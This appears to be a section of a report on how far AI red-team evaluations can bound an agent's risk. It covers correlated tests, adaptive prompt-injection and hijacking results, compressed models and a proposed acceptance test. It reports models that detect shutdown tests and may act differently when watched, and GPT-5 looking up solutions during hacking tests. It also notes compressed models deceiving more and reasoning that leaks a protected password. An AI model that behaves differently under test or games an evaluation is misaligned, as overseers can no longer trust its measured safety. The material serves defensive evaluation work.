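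Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many tests such evidence requires. A bound of 0.1% on the failure rate takes 2,995 tests without a failure, and a bound of 0.01% takes 29,956. Passing all 520 prompts in a benchmark the size of the widely used AdvBench is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would do so only 0.5% of the time. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass them all 95% of the time. Comparing two models takes more tests than bounding the failure rate of one. If one model fails 1% of the time and another half as often, a company needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

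These figures assume independent tests, but many test sets contain several versions of the same few attacks. A rough correction is

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each attack and ρ measures how strongly their outcomes agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 300 tests are 30 attacks in ten wordings each and ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 158 independent tests, and the bound is 1.9%. If all ten wordings always succeed or fail together, the company has really run 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5%. An attacker who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has likewise run one test.

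The attacks must also be able to succeed against a weak agent. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against hijacking, used an automated attacker that adapts to its target, but the attacker found nothing that worked against most of the models and defences tested. The paper does not count this as robustness, because the search had failed. Kaur recommends trying every attack method on a system with a known weakness. If a method breaks 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that an agent is unsafe by nine, but a failed campaign is no evidence either way if the method breaks 90% of both.

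### Risk over many steps and attempts

An agent run has many steps. If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per step | 10 steps | 69 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.7% | 39% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 50% | 99% |

In practice the steps are not independent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. A company that measures the risk on short runs and applies the formula to long ones will therefore underestimate the risk.

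*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple model of this. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up a hidden error. After that, each step has a 5% chance of turning the error into a failure and some chance r of correcting it. A 100-step run fails about 69% of the time if r is 5%, but about 23% of the time if r is 50%, even though the agent is just as prone to new errors. Giving the office assistant a way to check its work, such as reading back a calendar entry, may therefore help more than using a slightly more careful model.

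*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that correlated errors make long tasks exponentially less reliable than the formula for independent errors predicts. Correlation makes the formula too optimistic when the error rate per step comes from short runs, but too pessimistic when the rate is an average over complete long runs. Suppose a company counts 100 errors in 100 runs of 100 steps each, an average of 1% per step. If the errors were independent, about 63 runs would contain at least one, but if they came in groups of ten within a run, at most ten runs would.

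Repeated attacks are not independent. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US centre CAISI tried five malicious goals against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so the attacks must have failed repeatedly in some cases. The goals also differed greatly in difficulty and harm, so an average can hide the result for the goal a company cares about most. For example, running a malicious script succeeded often, while stealing a large amount of data succeeded less often but would do great damage.

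An attacker's chance of success also depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, each tested ten times without a success. These results show, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at single stages if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has passed. An office assistant that saves notes between runs is closer to the second case, because text planted in the notes during one run is still there in the next.

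### When a published score does not carry over

All these bounds apply to attacks and requests like those in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The margin of error is wider for all similar questions, and two models that clearly differ on the fixed set may not do so on the broader one. A company nearly always needs the broader figure, but even that may not apply to its users, who may send different kinds of questions. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chat messages and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the messages. The messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

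*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how much a fixed set of attacks understates the risk for agents that browse the web. It tested 1,024 planted instructions as written, then let an attacker revise them, for up to 64 total attempts per instruction. The last column covers only attacks meant to change something, such as a setting or an order.

| Model | Weights | Original attacks | Revised attacks | Revised, changing something |
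|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | closed | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | open | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | open | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

On the original attacks, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look equally safe. After revision, attacks that change something succeed three times as often against Kimi K2 as against GPT-5.5. Some of the overall increase in successful attacks comes from allowing 64 attempts instead of one, but a real attacker can also make 64 attempts. Both open-weight models date from 2025, so the figures don't cover their successors.

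An agent can remain vulnerable to prompt injection even with a defence added. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on Qwen3-4B, including Meta SecAlign, and found that some that did very well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of attacks adapted to the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that Progent, which checks tool calls against a permission policy outside the model, did better. Fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adapted ones 2.6%, although the adapted attacks all followed one handwritten pattern.

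A test result may not hold for different tools or prompts. In the same study, attackers hijacked the undefended agent in 58% of cases in a team chat application, 19% in banking and none in an office workspace. A company that tested a defence only in the workspace would get a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. In a study of 14 closed models, summarised in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), agents often coped with technical faults but failed when a request was reworded without changing its meaning.

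**Other languages.** AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench, which several studies in earlier sections use, each test only one language, according to *Lumen-bench* (2026). In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), ten models called a search tool instead of declining for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% of those in other languages.

A model can be either less safe or harder to attack in another language than in English. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes joint tests in which one model passed 57.1% of safety tests in English and 47.4% in Farsi, while another was harder to attack in Farsi in one category. The testers suspect that the second model was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, since its tool calls also failed more often. They expect such models to become less safe in Farsi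 as they become more capable in it.

**A compressed or altered copy.** *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that storing each of a model's weights in 4 bits made it deceive more often and carry out more harmful requests, though it still followed clear instructions well. Staff using the model would probably not notice the change. Other research reviewed in *Silent Alarm* (2026) found that compression sometimes strengthens refusals, so a company can't predict the effect and has to measure it.

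CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its own users. To check that the compression and settings had not damaged the model, CAISI reproduced the developer's scores on a science test and a mathematics test. This is a sensible check on ability, but if safeguards and ability can change separately, it does not confirm that the refusals are intact. The same applies to a fine-tuned copy, which may have lost refusals without losing ability.

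Dziemian (2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. A test that grades only the agent's final reply would count these hijacked runs as safe.

A model's reasoning can leak secrets too. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an attack in which DeepSeek V4 Pro answered with a harmless status message, but its reasoning, which the API also returned, contained a password it had been told to protect. On standard tests, Kimi K2.6 scored 93.8 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.0. When an attacking model adapted its attempts and the graders also read the reasoning, Kimi's score fell to 58.1 and Claude's to 90.0. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, commissioned the study, and each model faced only about a dozen attacks in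 each area. Because both the attacks and the grading changed, the scores don't show how much of the drop came from reading the reasoning.

In 80% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's unguarded shutdown runs, Concordia AI saw signs that the model had detected the test. If a model adopts the same cautious strategy whenever it suspects a test, running more tests of the same kind only measures that strategy again. A company can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real records with the names changed, and it can later compare the results with logs of actual use.

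### The developer's policy and the company's rules

A developer writes its safety policy for all users at once, so the policy covers matters such as weapons, self-harm and fraud. An office has its own rules, such as letting only managers see leave dates or requiring approval for large invoices. A model can follow the developer's policy perfectly and still break the office's rules, because nobody trained it on them. The developer's policy also sometimes forbids help that a security team needs.

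NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI*, a recipe last updated in February 2026, is meant to help companies close this gap in open-weight models. It has four steps:

1. The company tests the model for harmful content and security weaknesses, and compares the results with its own limits.
2. It fine-tunes the model on safety data, using answers from the model itself or a close relative. It then repeats the tests and checks that the model can still do its ordinary tasks.
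3. It packages the model that passed and deploys it.
4. It adds guard models that screen messages while the model runs.

The hardware requirement is eight data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which many companies would have to rent.

NVIDIA reports that the recipe raised a model's content safety score from 88% to 94% and its security score from 56% to 63%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. NVIDIA has an interest in these results because it sells the hardware and software that the recipe uses. The content score comes from text prompts and replies. NVIDIA lists the collections behind both content tests among the recipe's datasets, so the test prompts may resemble the training data. The security score is the share of attack types on which the model did better than average, so it depends on how other models perform. A score of 63% does not mean that 37% of attacks succeed.

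Neither score measures tool calls, and NVIDIA gives no figure for needless refusals. The datasets also reflect general ideas of harm, so a company that runs the recipe unchanged gets a model closer to NVIDIA's policy than to its own. To train the model on its own rules, the company would have to write examples from its own work, including harmless requests that look forbidden. Some rules don't belong in training, such as those that depend on whether the person asking is a manager, because the harness can check the staff directory more reliably than a model can infer the answer from a message.

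### An acceptance test

An acceptance test checks the finished agent against limits that the company sets beforehand. For the office assistant, it could go as follows:

1. **Identify the weights.** The company compares the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the developer published. It also records the compression, the system prompt, the settings and the version of the harness. If it has fine-tuned the model, it fingerprints its own copy.
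2. **Set the limits.** It writes down the rules, the failure rate it will accept for each kind of harm, and the number of tests.
3. **Use the real tools.** The complete assistant runs with its actual mail and calendar tools, permission limits and guard model, on invented or copied data.
4. **Attack it.** Testers start with public attacks and then revise them against this particular assistant, making several attempts in every language the office uses. They try the same attacks with the protections switched off, to confirm that the attacks can work.
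5. **Give it harmless work.** The tasks include ordinary requests and ones that only look forbidden.
6. **Read the trajectories.** Graders check tool calls, results and reasoning as well as replies.
7. **Repeat the test after every change.**

The best public attacks to start with are those that have beaten the more resistant models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an analysis of the Gray Swan competition, found that these attacks often worked on less resistant models too, but the reverse was rare.

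The rate of needless refusals has a margin of error too. If the assistant refuses 6 of 300 harmless tasks, the measured rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. The company has to decide whether staff would tolerate a rate of about 4.3%.

Reading trajectories can uncover problems that scores hide. In the Princeton study, the most common violation in simulated customer service was a wrong charge or refund, which final scores alone did not reveal. When NIST reviewed records of hacking tests, it found three runs in which GPT-5 had looked up the solution online, so its score overstated its skill.

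Repeating a test until the assistant passes makes the pass weaker evidence of a low failure rate. If a company tries twenty versions of a system prompt, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each version on 300 new attacks, there is a 63% chance that at least one version resists all 300. Reusing the same attacks is worse, because the company will end up fitting the prompt to them. It should hold back some attacks and use them only on the version it intends to deploy.

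An agent needs a new test after changes such as new weights, a different level of compression, a new tool or an edited system prompt. Much of the test can run automatically, so most of the effort in repeating it goes into the adaptive attacks. An incident is also a reason to retest. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends verifying and strengthening an agent's containment before it resumes work. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them.

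Official guidance covers parts of such a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft whose intended readers include companies deploying AI. The draft covers choosing objectives, running benchmarks and reporting results, including how to qualify claims, but not attackers who adapt. NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document, leaves out both adversarial testing and agents. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a draft four-stage method for designing a company's own assessment. NIST's draft list of attacks on agents, published in November 2026, can help testers choose what to try.

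If the assistant passes, the company could say that none of 300 independent attacks of the listed kinds made this version send data outside the company, and that the success rate of such attacks is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. It could also report that the assistant refused 6 of 300 harmless tasks. It could not say that attackers succeed less than 1% of the time, because they may use other attacks. To make a claim about every attack, the company needs a limit in the software, such as a block on outside addresses in each tool that can send text.
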